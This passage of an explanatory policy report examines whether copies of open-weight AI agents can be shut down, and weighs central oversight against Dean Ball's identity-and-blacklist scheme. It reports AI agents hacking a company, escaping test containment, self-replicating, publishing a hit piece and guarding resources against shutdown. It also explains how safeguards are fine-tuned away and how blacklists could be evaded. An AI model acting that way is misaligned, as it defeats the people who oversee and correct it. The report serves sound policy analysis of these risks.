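# Open-weight AI agents that no developer or state can shut down

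## Open weights, AI agents and what it means to shut one down

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, given suitable hardware. A closed model's parameters stay on machines that its developer controls or contracts for, and other people use the model through a service such as an app or API. The developer can withdraw a closed model if it discovers a fault. Once it has published a model's weights, it can release a corrected version and ask people to switch, but it cannot retrieve copies of the old one.

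### Weights, inference and agents

A model's weights, or parameters, are the billions or trillions of numbers it acquires in training. Training is slow and very expensive. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, needs only the weights, a program that can load them and a machine with enough memory. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, uses "open-weight" rather than the common label "open source" for most downloadable models, because developers seldom release the training data and training code as well. Someone who has the weights can still run the model without that data or code, even if they could not have trained it themselves.

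A model on its own turns text or images into more text. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a payment account, and run in a loop. The model proposes an action, an ordinary program carries it out and feeds the result back, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. The model and the program can run on different machines. With a closed model, the program is often on the user's computer while the model runs in the developer's data centre. With a downloaded model, both can run on the same machine, and neither needs to contact the developer.

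A copy here means one running instance of a model, with whatever instructions, memory and changes it carries. Two copies of the same weights may be doing different things for different people, and ending one affects neither the other nor the file from which both started. "Shutting down a model" can therefore mean two things: the developer of a closed model can end every copy by no longer serving it, but someone has to find the copies of an open-weight model and end them one at a time.

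### What publishing the weights changes

A set of weights is a file, and copying it takes little more than storage and bandwidth. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the consequence with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have withdrawn its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because people were downloading it more than three million times a month. A website can stop offering a file, which makes it harder to find, but existing copies keep working and their owners can pass them on.

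Publishing a model's weights also means the developer can no longer see what people do with it. A developer that runs a closed service can check who its customers are, look for patterns of abuse and cut off accounts, but it can't do any of this when the model runs on somebody else's machine.

Some safeguards are separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, and anyone running a downloaded model can leave them out. Others are refusals that the developer has trained into the weights. Fine-tuning, a short round of further training on chosen examples, can remove these. Researchers have tried to make models resist it, but fewer than 100 examples can undo that protection, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an international scientific review. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), an essay against restricting release, points out that the same attack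 also worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model whose developer sold fine-tuning as a service. But that developer still held the altered model and could stop serving it.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data lasts better, because the model would have to be taught that material from scratch. The Chinese company Moonshot AI removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of its latest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the released version solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version without the cuts. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, so the cuts reversed only a small part of the improvement made in a few months.

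### The leading open-weight models of late 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranks large open-weight models in *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*. In November 2026, the top four models each came from a different Chinese developer. The table also includes a much smaller model that scored almost as well.

| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Parameters active at once | Score |
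|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 341 |
| Hy4 | Tencent | 774 billion | 50 billion | 327 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 552 billion | 16 billion | 324 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.AI | 753 billion | 40 billion | 323 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Alibaba | 180 billion | 6 billion | 320 |

These models use only a fraction of their parameters for each piece of text, which saves computation. The machine still has to hold all of them in memory, so the memory a copy needs depends on the total number of parameters.

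Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro in early November on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). The model is close in ability to the best closed models on sale. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) notes that it scored 55 points on another Artificial Analysis index in October, against 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 53 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and that no open-weight model had come so near the top before. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) estimates that open-weight models usually trail the best closed models by several months.

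K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with further training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. The K3 weights take up 1.56 terabytes in the listing by Spheron, a cloud computing company, so they fit on a single consumer hard drive. Running the model is harder. The simplest way is to use one server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, into which the model barely fits, or eight of AMD's MI355X, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) by the makers of vLLM, a program for serving open-weight models. With Nvidia's slightly older B200, it takes at least sixteen chips.

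GLM-5.3 needs less hardware and can run on one server with eight B200 chips, according to vLLM's *GLM 5.3*. A compressed edition, *GLM-5.3-W4A8*, stores most of the numbers less precisely, which shrinks the weights from 704 to 372 gigabytes. Its developers measured no loss of accuracy and ran it on eight H20s, weaker chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

A leading open-weight model needs a more powerful machine than a laptop, of the kind found in data centres, universities and medium-sized companies. Users don't have to own that machine, because they can buy access to the model from a company that hosts it. Artificial Analysis counts more than fifteen companies selling access to K3.1 Pro and more than twenty-five selling access to GLM-5.3. Many agents built on open-weight models therefore depend on a commercial host, much as agents built on closed models depend on the developer,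 but a user turned away by one host can try another.

### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, such as fraud or a cyberattack, and the system does what that person wants. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it, so it can cause harm that nobody intended.

Official definitions of loss of control differ in how severe the loss must be. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* reserves the term for cases in which systems "operate outside of anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely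 costly or impossible", wording that Gruetzemacher (2026) adopts in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*. An agent that ignores a stop command for an hour might meet the European definition but would not meet the report's.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes active loss of control, where a system circumvents or opposes oversight, from passive loss of control, where people hand over important decisions because competitors do or because they trust the results. This report is mostly about the active kind, especially rogue agents, which pursue something neither their developer nor their operator intended or allowed.

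AI agents have already broken into other people's systems and broken out of a test environment, according to Sourbut's *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026). In the best-known example, OpenAI models hacked another company, as ABC News reported in July in *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026). Sourbut classes full escape as still hypothetical.

### Three ways in which nobody stops a copy

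People who warn of AI that "nobody can stop" may have any of three situations in mind, and the remedies differ.

An operator may refuse to stop a copy of an agent, or just not bother. In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun published an article attacking a programmer who had rejected its code, as he recounts in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Its operator later came forward anonymously. According to the copy of the account at Longterm Wiki, the operator had rotated between models from several companies, so that no one company saw everything the agent was doing, and left it running for six days after the article appeared. Nothing in the account shows that the models were open-weight. The programmer did not know who the operator was, but because the operator could have switched the agent off at any time, this was not loss of control by the stricter definition.

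An operator may also abandon a copy. In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a work of speculative design, Hu and Fangting (2026) consider agents whose owner dies, loses the digital keys or belongs to an online collective that drifts apart. An abandoned agent on an ordinary cloud account lasts until the bill goes unpaid, and one on an office server lasts until somebody notices the machine and switches it off. The agents Hu and Fangting describe are more durable because each runs on blockchain infrastructure and pays its costs from its own wallet. When the wallet is empty the agent freezes, and anyone can revive it by sending it money. Their imagined future starts from a real project, Spore.fun, which since 2024 has run agents that have wallets and social-media accounts, issue digital tokens to raise funds and create successors.

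Finally, a copy may control its own money and computing power, so it can keep running without relying on an owner's neglect. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) uses its title as the term for an agent that obtains and spends enough resources to keep itself running without a fixed human sponsor. Such an agent could rent another machine when it lost one.

A court order or a fine may work against the first operator once the police have identified them. An abandoned copy has no operator to fine, but nobody is defending it either, so whoever finds the machine can turn it off. The copy keeps itself running only in the last situation.

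### Where a copy can be cut off

Every running copy depends on things that other people supply. Gruetzemacher lists data centres, networks and power among the dependencies a government might use to contain an AI system at large scale. The personal essay *AI shutdown stops being a reliable universal control by roughly 2027–2032* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) divides "pulling the plug" into separate switches, including credentials, money, computing and network access. There are six main points at which a single copy could be shut down, and publishing the weights changes who controls most of them.

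| Stopping point | Who holds it for a closed model | Who holds it for a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Process: end the program doing the inference | The developer, for all copies at once | Whoever administers the machine, for that copy only |
| Host machine: switch it off or isolate it | The developer or its data-centre contractor | The operator, or the company that rents out the machine |
| Cloud account: close it | The developer, or a cloud company that resells the model | Each cloud company for its own customers; nobody, if the operator owns the hardware |
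| Payment: block the money | The developer, banks and card companies | Banks and card companies, and the issuers of some digital currencies |
| Network: cut the connection | The developer, internet providers and states | Internet providers and states |
| Chip: stop or slow the processor | Whoever controls a kill switch, if the chip has one | The same |

For a closed model, the first column lists few names, and the developer appears in nearly every row. The developer has the technical means to stop the model and, as its owner, the legal right to do so, which makes it what this report calls a shutdown authority. A state that wants the model stopped can send an order to that one company. For a downloaded model, different parties can hold the right and the means. A court may be entitled to shut down a copy but not know where it is, and the company hosting that copy may not know what is on its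 server.

The measures in the table also differ in how much they achieve. Closing a cloud account stops the copy running there, but anyone can load the weights again elsewhere. A copy on hardware its operator owns has no cloud account to close, and it can keep running after its network connection is cut, though it can then do little beyond the room it is in.

### The tradeoff, and what changes without a villain

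If a few companies and governments keep control of the most capable models, they decide who may use them and on what terms, and everyone else has to trust them. Tse and colleagues argue for spreading control because it lets outsiders do research they otherwise could not, keeps private data on the premises, supports languages that large developers neglect, and gives people outside a small set of countries and laboratories a say in how AI develops. But spreading control also spreads whatever harm the models can do, and leaves more people to decide whether to prevent it. Casper and colleagues trace both the benefits and the harms to people being able to use and adapt the models without central control.

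Most of the argument about this tradeoff has concerned misuse, and assessing that risk starts with the people who might misuse a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and identifies highly motivated malicious actors as the concern. One can try to estimate how many such actors there are, how much a model would add to what they can already do, and how far the law deters them.

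That assessment does not apply to a rogue agent. Its operator may be careful, well-meaning and already in compliance with a law against misuse, so the law would not change what they do. The risk depends on how often copies go wrong, how many are running and what happens to a copy after it goes wrong. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse, and they say they will add it if such evidence appears. A closed model can go wrong in the same way, and might do so in many copies at once, so the question is how much worse the outcome becomes when no one can withdraw the copies.

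## The case that unstoppable copies call for central oversight

People who want central oversight of AI think outcomes are far worse when no one can withdraw the copies. Much of their reasoning follows an argument the philosopher Nick Bostrom made about technology in general.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, with mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes mostly to luck. One of his examples is a world in which anyone with some metal, some glass and a source of electricity could make and set off a nuclear weapon.

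Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. In the default condition, states have limited ability to stop people before they act, the world has limited ability to solve problems that need every country's cooperation, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation if they could, even if doing so badly harmed them.

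Bostrom's remedies depend on who would do the damage. If a small group could do it, states would need preventive policing that could stop almost anyone who tried, and he thinks this might require mass surveillance in an extreme case. If the danger came from governments or companies with reasons to take harmful actions, the world would need global governance strong enough to stop them. He leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true.

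### When the destructive actor is not a person

Police can look for the few people in Bostrom's argument who would destroy civilisation, the threat of prison may deter some of them, and most of them lack the skill to do much. These protections are weaker against a rogue agent. It can do damage without malice, while pursuing an ordinary goal that its operator worded badly. The threat of prison does not deter it, and arresting its operator stops the copy only if the operator still controls it.

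Some people will also give agents destructive goals on purpose. In 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, an open-source project got around the model's safety filters and turned it into ChaosGPT, an agent instructed to "destroy humanity". It compiled research on nuclear weapons and tweeted to try to influence people, according to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). OpenAI could have cut the project off because GPT-4 was a closed model, but the best downloadable models are now much more capable than GPT-4 was.

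Bostrom also considers technologies that carry a hidden risk of accidentally destroying civilisation. Before the first nuclear test, some physicists wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer commissioned a report, which predicted that it would not. A rogue agent is closer to this case than to easily made nuclear weapons. But the physicists had one test, which they could have called off, whereas nobody can stop all the tests that thousands of people run once a developer has published a model.

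### The argument in steps

The argument for central oversight has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible.
2. People will modify some copies in dangerous ways, and other copies will misbehave without anyone intending it.
3. A capable enough copy can persist, by keeping itself running and setting up further copies.
4. No authority can stop all the copies that persist.
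5. Therefore, control has to come before release.

Hardly anyone disputes that releasing a model's weights is irreversible. Even Tse and colleagues, who favour openness, call release "one-directional". This gives an undecided developer a reason to wait, since it can still release a closed model's weights later. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that the risks of a released model cross borders, and concludes that all countries share an interest in managing misuse.

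The premise about misbehaving copies rests on the changes people make to a model after its developer has tested it. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that a safety evaluation covers one set of weights. Other people then fine-tune those weights, merge them with other models, compress them or build agents around them, and upload the results for others to modify again. No one has to test these versions before using them. According to Tse and colleagues, people can also unintentionally weaken a model's safety training by fine-tuning on ordinary, widely used datasets.

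In the experiments in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), all the models that broke into machines and copied themselves were publicly available. Surviving in a controlled experiment is easier than surviving on the open internet, so these results don't settle whether capable copies could persist there. Supporters of central oversight add that a weak agent may become more capable. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) raises the possibility of agents copying their own software onto the internet, acquiring resources and improving themselves until they become extremely dangerous months or years later.

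*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that nobody has the authority to stop a population of self-copying agents across all the organisations and networks where it would spread. A company that deploys an agent can take precautions in advance by limiting the agent's spending, computing and number of copies, or by choosing a model too weak to replicate.

The conclusion does not follow from the four premises alone. An authority that cannot stop every copy may still be able to stop enough of them. Old computer worms survive for years on neglected machines, and people tolerate them because they do limited damage. The argument therefore also requires that a few surviving agents could do enough harm to justify the burdens of preventing it. Control before release must also be feasible, and the people in control must not do something worse with their power. The economist Robin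 Hanson made a similar objection to Bostrom, that stronger global governance could become a single point of failure.

### Ten thousand modifiers

Advocates of central oversight put a lot of weight on numbers. Most people who modify a model will do nothing dangerous, but a small risk from each adds up. If N people each modify a model, and each has an independent chance p of producing a dangerous agent that persists, the chance of at least one such agent is:

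P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If 10,000 people modify a model, each might have an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful agent that no one can shut down. The chance that none of them does is then 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or about 37%. That leaves a 63% chance that at least one does, even though each person almost certainly will not produce one.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, apply the same formula to a group of well-meaning people, any of whom can take a step on behalf of everybody. Each person estimates the step's value with random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If the step is harmful by an amount equal to the typical size of the errors (one standard deviation), each person has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it a good idea. With four people, the chance that at least one acts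 is about 50%.

This applies to the decision to publish a model as well as to how people use it afterwards. Several developers compete to publish the leading open-weight models, and a harmful model can get out if just one of them misjudges a release. Bostrom and colleagues propose a milder remedy than central control. They want people in this position to be more reluctant to act alone, either by discussing the decision with the others or by raising their own standard of proof. In a version of their model with four people, each should act only if the estimated benefit exceeds one standard deviation. But the remedy works fully only if everyone adopts it, and nothing obliges a developer to do so.

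The 63% figure depends heavily on the assumption that the modifiers' risks are independent, but the modifiers start from the same few models. Tse and colleagues warn that a flaw in a widely used model can cause failures in many applications at once. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has a hidden flaw, that the flaw gives each modifier a 1% chance of producing a dangerous agent, and that without the flaw nobody produces one. The average risk per modifier is still 1 in 10,000, but the chance that at least one modifier produces a dangerous agent is about 1% instead of 63%.

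| Assumption | Chance of at least one dangerous agent | Average number of such agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent modifiers, 1 in 10,000 each | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 10,000 independent modifiers, 1 in 10,000 each | 63% | 1 |
| 100,000 independent modifiers, 1 in 10,000 each | Over 99.9% | 10 |
| 10,000 modifiers, all depending on one possible flaw | 1% | 1 (usually none, but about 100 if the flaw exists) |

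If the copies share a flaw, most likely nothing will happen, but if something does, about a hundred agents will be dangerous at the same time. Years without an incident would then be weak evidence of safety, and authorities that could cope with one rogue agent might be unable to cope with a hundred.

Someone who removes a model's safeguards can also upload the result, and many people may then run that version without modifying anything, so counting modifiers may be a poor way to estimate the number of dangerous copies. Some people will try to produce a persistent agent. A hundred such people who each have a 1 in 100 chance of succeeding create as much risk as 10,000 careless people who each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing one by accident.

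Nobody has measured p, so 63% is an illustration, not a forecast. p is also the product of several other probabilities. If one modification in a hundred leads to serious misbehaviour, and one misbehaving agent in a hundred can survive attempts to stop it, p is 1 in 10,000. If today's agents cannot survive such attempts, p is zero, and it makes no difference how many people modify the model.

### Controlling training instead of copies

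Toh and Jain propose controlling models at release through three tiers of access: freely downloadable models for learning, more capable research models for registered users, and no public weights for the most capable models. A system's tier would depend on both its autonomy and its general ability. Systems at the top of their autonomy scale can acquire resources, start other agents or change how they themselves run. These would belong in or near the most restricted tier even if their other abilities were modest. Toh and Jain want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to define the tiers and oversee access.

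Peter Barnett, who has worked on AI policy at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, would intervene earlier. His paper *The Closing Window* (2026), about how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, considers a regime in which states ban training runs above a set amount of computation, restrict research that would make this limit less effective, and check that others comply. They would also move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and track chip production so that new chips go only there.

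The regime builds on a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which Barnett co-wrote. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run of more than 10^24 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The upper limit is low by current standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b about five times. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

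Barnett's regime would let people keep running existing models, because he does not consider them catastrophically dangerous. If someone did create a catastrophically dangerous model, states would also have to monitor inference, either to detect forbidden uses, such as work on biological weapons, or to verify that chips ran only approved models. They would have to monitor even small clusters if those could run the dangerous model. Barnett thinks that containing dangerous capabilities this way "may prove prohibitively difficult", and that never training such a model would cost far less.

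The hardware figures for current models support his point. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which makes it hard to hide, but running one takes far fewer. The compressed edition of GLM-5.3 can run on eight H20 chips, well below the treaty's limit of sixteen H100s. If GLM-5.3 were catastrophically dangerous, inspectors would have to look for single servers in universities and ordinary companies. Perhaps the best reply to people who dislike central oversight because it is intrusive is that controlling training means watching a limited number of very large facilities, whereas containing a dangerous model after its release could require something like the mass surveillance that Bostrom describes.

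Waiting is also risky. Scher and colleagues expect that the longer states delay an agreement, the more likely AI hardware is to spread and the chip supply chain is to stop depending on a few producers. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation, which is why the treaty restricts research as well as chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

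In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) ask states to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop dangerous AI development if they decide to. This is less than an immediate halt, and someone who doubts that AI will escape control could still want the option.

Barnett and Scher compare four futures and rate the risk of losing control of AI as low only under an international halt. They rate it as high under light regulation, where they expect developers to release very capable open models. They also rate it as high if the US government races ahead and tries to dominate AI, so they do not think that concentrating power is enough to make AI safe. They give the halt a medium risk of locking in something like a lasting authoritarian regime, the same rating they give light regulation. By their assessment, central oversight would therefore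 reduce the risk of losing control of AI but not the risk that people abuse power.

### "No plan" for open models

Most work on controlling AI concerns models inside the leading companies. A 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, argues that this work does not protect the world from open-weight models. A company such as Anthropic may learn to monitor its agents and stop them when they misbehave, but many people will run open-weight models of similar ability with few precautions or none.

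Most researchers the writer asked about this were much less worried about open models than about closed ones. They usually replied that the best closed models would stay well ahead, so any loss of control would appear first inside a company. The 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models hacked another company fits that prediction.

But an early warning is useful only if somebody acts on it before open models catch up. A company that discovers a dangerous tendency in its own model can fix it, but another company's open-weight model may develop the same tendency six months later, and the fix won't protect that model unless its developer adopts it before release. Having open models close behind also has some benefit, because people will try to misuse them while they are still fairly weak, and governments may learn from small disasters before larger ones become possible.

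*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a February 2026 follow-up, quotes a stronger version of the reply from Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the scenario *AI 2027*. He thought that a minor developer might publish a model in 2028 as capable as the best of early 2027. But by then an "army of superintelligences" would be at work in the economy and the military, and would probably discover terrorists who used the open model to build a biological weapon. His example is about misuse, but the same systems could presumably hunt for rogue agents.

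The follow-up objects that this would amount to surveillance of most of the world's users of open models, backed by military force, and that no country could impose it alone and it would take too long to set up. It also notes that models already give some help with biological weapons, while the superintelligences meant to protect people from such weapons do not exist. Kokotajlo's reply still involves central oversight in effect, because whoever controlled the most powerful closed models would be policing everyone else's and would need enough reach to find a copy running on a single server.

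The writer does not support regulating open models today and values them as one of the few checks on the power of the leading AI companies. In the posts, the writer asks for another way to deal with loss of control, having not found one.

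## The view that self-sustaining agents will come whatever is banned

Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, thinks that nobody can prevent ownerless agents. In *On the Loose* (2026), an essay published in September in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he predicts agents that pay for their own computing and run in no single place where a person could switch them off. Supporters of central oversight hope to prevent such agents, while supporters of decentralization hope that many independent holders of capable models will keep them in check. Ball sees a case for more open-weight models for self-defence, but he concentrates on designing an institution that would reward agents for behaving lawfully and cut off those that don't.

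### Why Ball thinks nobody can prevent them

The essay opens with the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into another company, Hugging Face. The models' weights stayed on OpenAI's computers, and the agents did not try to copy themselves or find other machines, so OpenAI could have stopped them by switching off the hardware. Ball expects that later agents could not be stopped this way. Companies want agents that can work for long periods, spend money and build their own tools, and the same abilities would help an agent sustain itself. An agent with a long-term goal may also protect its money, passwords and copies because it can't reach the goal without them. A company that learned to train this tendency away could not make every other developer do the same.

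Some people also plan to release such agents on purpose. Ball has met several who told him so, some of them with considerable resources. Some see this as performance art, and others are convinced that mere computation can never be unsafe.

Deliberate release is the strongest part of Ball's case, because it requires no accident or failure of training. One determined person with an open-weight model would be enough if the agent could then survive. The evidence from accidents is weaker. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed in summer 2026 that agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests, according to a report by Ben Hayum for CNAS, a Washington think tank. Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) describes Hayum's main worry as agents that never stop. Escaping a test is much easier than paying for computers and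 avoiding takedown for months. Ball writes only that today's best systems "may well" have the abilities required.

Even if the first self-sovereign agent is inevitable, a ban could still reduce how many there are. If 100,000 people each have an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of producing one, they will produce ten on average. A ban that deterred nine in ten of those people would cut the average to one, though it would probably not prevent such agents entirely, since the chance of at least one would still be 63%. Ball admits that he has little idea how many self-sovereign agents there will be, because they may not earn much on their own. His claim that no regulation "will solve the problem" could therefore be true even if regulation made the problem much smaller.

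His claim is also partly a judgement about politics. He thinks that probably nobody could have done anything, even in the best circumstances, because governments understood so little about AI. That reason does not show that an international halt to training, of the kind Barnett and Scher propose, would fail if states adopted it. A halt might still work unless the models already in circulation can sustain themselves, in which case it would come too late.

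### Why he opposes a total ban

Ball distinguishes self-sovereign agents from rogue ones, because some agents without owners might do useful work, obey the law and harm nobody. He argues that if the law barred all of them from legitimate business, those that needed money to keep running would have to get it through crime. He compares this to the way the War on Drugs worsened the trade it was meant to end.

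*Consider granting AIs freedom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further than Ball. It suggests bringing AI agents that ask for autonomy into the legal system and giving them many of the rights of adult humans, including the rights to own themselves and make contracts. Ball wants to let lawful self-sovereign agents trade because he expects this to reduce crime. His argument does not depend on what agents deserve, and he thinks they need not be conscious.

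The comparison with drugs is imperfect. Drug bans struggle partly because millions of people want something they can't buy legally. Someone who wants a translation or a piece of software can get it from an agent that has an owner, probably at a similar price, so a ban on dealing with ownerless agents would frustrate few customers. Ball also does not weigh the risk that agents will spend legal income on more computing and more copies of themselves. An agent that has behaved well so far may not continue to. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for identifying agents, points out that a credential verifying what an agent is does not guarantee how it will behave.

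### The institution he proposes

Ball wants every agent to have a persistent, unique identifier, like the Social Security number an American child gets and keeps for life. People would need identifiers too, so that others could trace an agent's actions to whoever is responsible. The information revealed would depend on who was acting and what they were doing.

| Who is acting | What the system would require | What would follow |
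|---|---|---|
| A person speaking online | At most, proof that a human is speaking | The person could stay anonymous |
| A person renting large-scale computing or ordering synthetic DNA | The person's identity | No anonymous purchases |
| An agent with a human user | A link to that user, visible to the other parties | The user would answer for negligence or malice |
| A lawful agent with no owner | The agent's own identifier | It could trade, with limits on property and physical equipment |
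| An ownerless agent that commits crimes | The same identifier, now on a blacklist | It would lose access to legitimate business, and its assets would be frozen |

Ball puts anonymous speech first among his design principles because he thinks a society without it has no real freedom of expression. He proposes the limits on property and equipment because he does not want ownerless agents buying the houses on his block and bulldozing them. An agent can operate any machine connected to the internet, but under his rules, one able to drive a bulldozer would be permitted to do so only if a human was responsible for it.

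He doubts that the US government could build the system, given its record and the public's distrust of federal identity schemes. He is not sure who could do it best. He suggests it may be a startup or nonprofit that does not yet exist, but expects that government would have to be a key partner. Little of the groundwork is in place. Forkast reports that the US intelligence agencies have no common identity system for software agents, and that their chief information officer has only proposed "digital birth certificates" for them. *AI Identity* cites a finding that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having identities of their own. The rest let agents use shared access keys or credentials borrowed from human staff.

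The link between an agent and its user is the best understood part. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, call it identity binding and divide it into two steps, checking who a person or company is and then attaching that identity to an agent or to its actions. They compare it to a car's licence plate, which a passer-by can read but only the registry can match to an owner. Similarly, a trusted intermediary could hold the user's name and disclose it only for purposes such as legal action. This would protect privacy better than Ball's version, in which everyone in a transaction can see whose agent it is.

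### One identifier per model or one per copy

Ball leaves open whether an identifier should belong to a whole model or to each copy of it. If it belonged to the model, crimes by one copy could blacklist every self-sovereign copy in the world, though he thinks the threshold would have to be much higher than one crime. He hopes this collective punishment would give the AI agents that will soon do most AI research a reason to align their successors well.

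Blacklisting a model for crimes committed by some of its copies would work badly for open-weight models. People modify them constantly, so somebody would have to decide how much fine-tuning makes a different model. A lawful copy could lose its income because of crimes by copies it had no contact with, which weakens the incentive to stay lawful. A company could also run a few criminal copies of a competitor's model to get it blacklisted.

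*A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) instead gives each copied agent a new identifier, because the copy's memory and history diverge from the original's. This is fairer, but a blacklisted agent could evade the blacklist by starting a copy, transferring its money to the copy and registering again. *AI Identity* notes that nobody can enforce uniqueness among copies of the same weights without tying each identity to a piece of hardware, and an agent that moves between rented machines has no fixed hardware.

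Some designs do without a central registry. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) favours identifiers that software generates cryptographically, which are unique even though no authority issues them. This might satisfy people who distrust a government register. It would also let agents get new identities with almost no effort or expense, unless businesses required something more before trusting a newcomer.

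### Whether an agent with something to hide would register

An agent would register so that it could deal with organisations that require registration. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) want organisations to admit only registered agents, so that most would refuse to deal with unregistered ones. They disagree with Ball about who may register. Their scheme requires every agent to be anchored to at least one identified person or company, so an ownerless agent could not register. Ownerless agents would then face something close to the total exclusion that Ball expects to lead to crime.

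Under Ball's rules, registration would attract agents that can earn more from lawful customers than from crime, but not those that support themselves by theft or whose creators told them to stay hidden. An agent could also run a registered copy for lawful work and an unregistered one for crime. Or it could pay a person to pose as its owner, as criminals do with shell companies.

One way to make registration mean something is to have the agent put up money that it forfeits if it misbehaves. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes deposits of cryptocurrency for this purpose. Suppose a crime would bring an agent a gain G, which it keeps, and there is a probability q that the authorities will catch it. If they do, it loses its deposit S and whatever its registered identity was worth to it, V. For an agent that only counts money, the crime does not pay if:

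q × (S + V) > G

When a new identity is free, V is close to zero, so the deposit alone has to deter crime. With a 10% chance of detection and a gain of $10,000, the deposit must exceed $100,000. Ball expects competition between agents to push pay for ordinary online work down to subsistence level, and an agent earning so little could not raise that much. A deposit large enough to deter criminals might therefore exclude the poor but honest agents that he hopes to bring into the lawful economy.

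### Enforcing a blacklist across borders

Ball writes about an American institution, but he also expects groups of agents to spread themselves over dozens of cloud companies. A blacklist would then have to bind hosts, banks and customers in many countries, and he names no body that could do this. Chan and colleagues note that agent identifiers are useful only if other parties recognise them, and that adoption is harder between organisations than within one because their systems may be incompatible. Rival states would also disagree about which agents belong on the list. A government might refuse to blacklist an agent that spied for it, or try to add agents that published its critics.

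Even if only the large cloud companies and banks of a few rich countries honoured the list, an agent on it would have fewer places to run and fewer ways to spend its money. But enforcement might be very hard in some of the remaining places. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) describes agents on decentralised networks that hold their own cryptographic keys and that nobody can override, because nobody can override the underlying network. A court can order a bank to freeze an account, but if only the agent holds the key to its cryptocurrency, there may be no company to receive the order.

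### Liability when there is no owner

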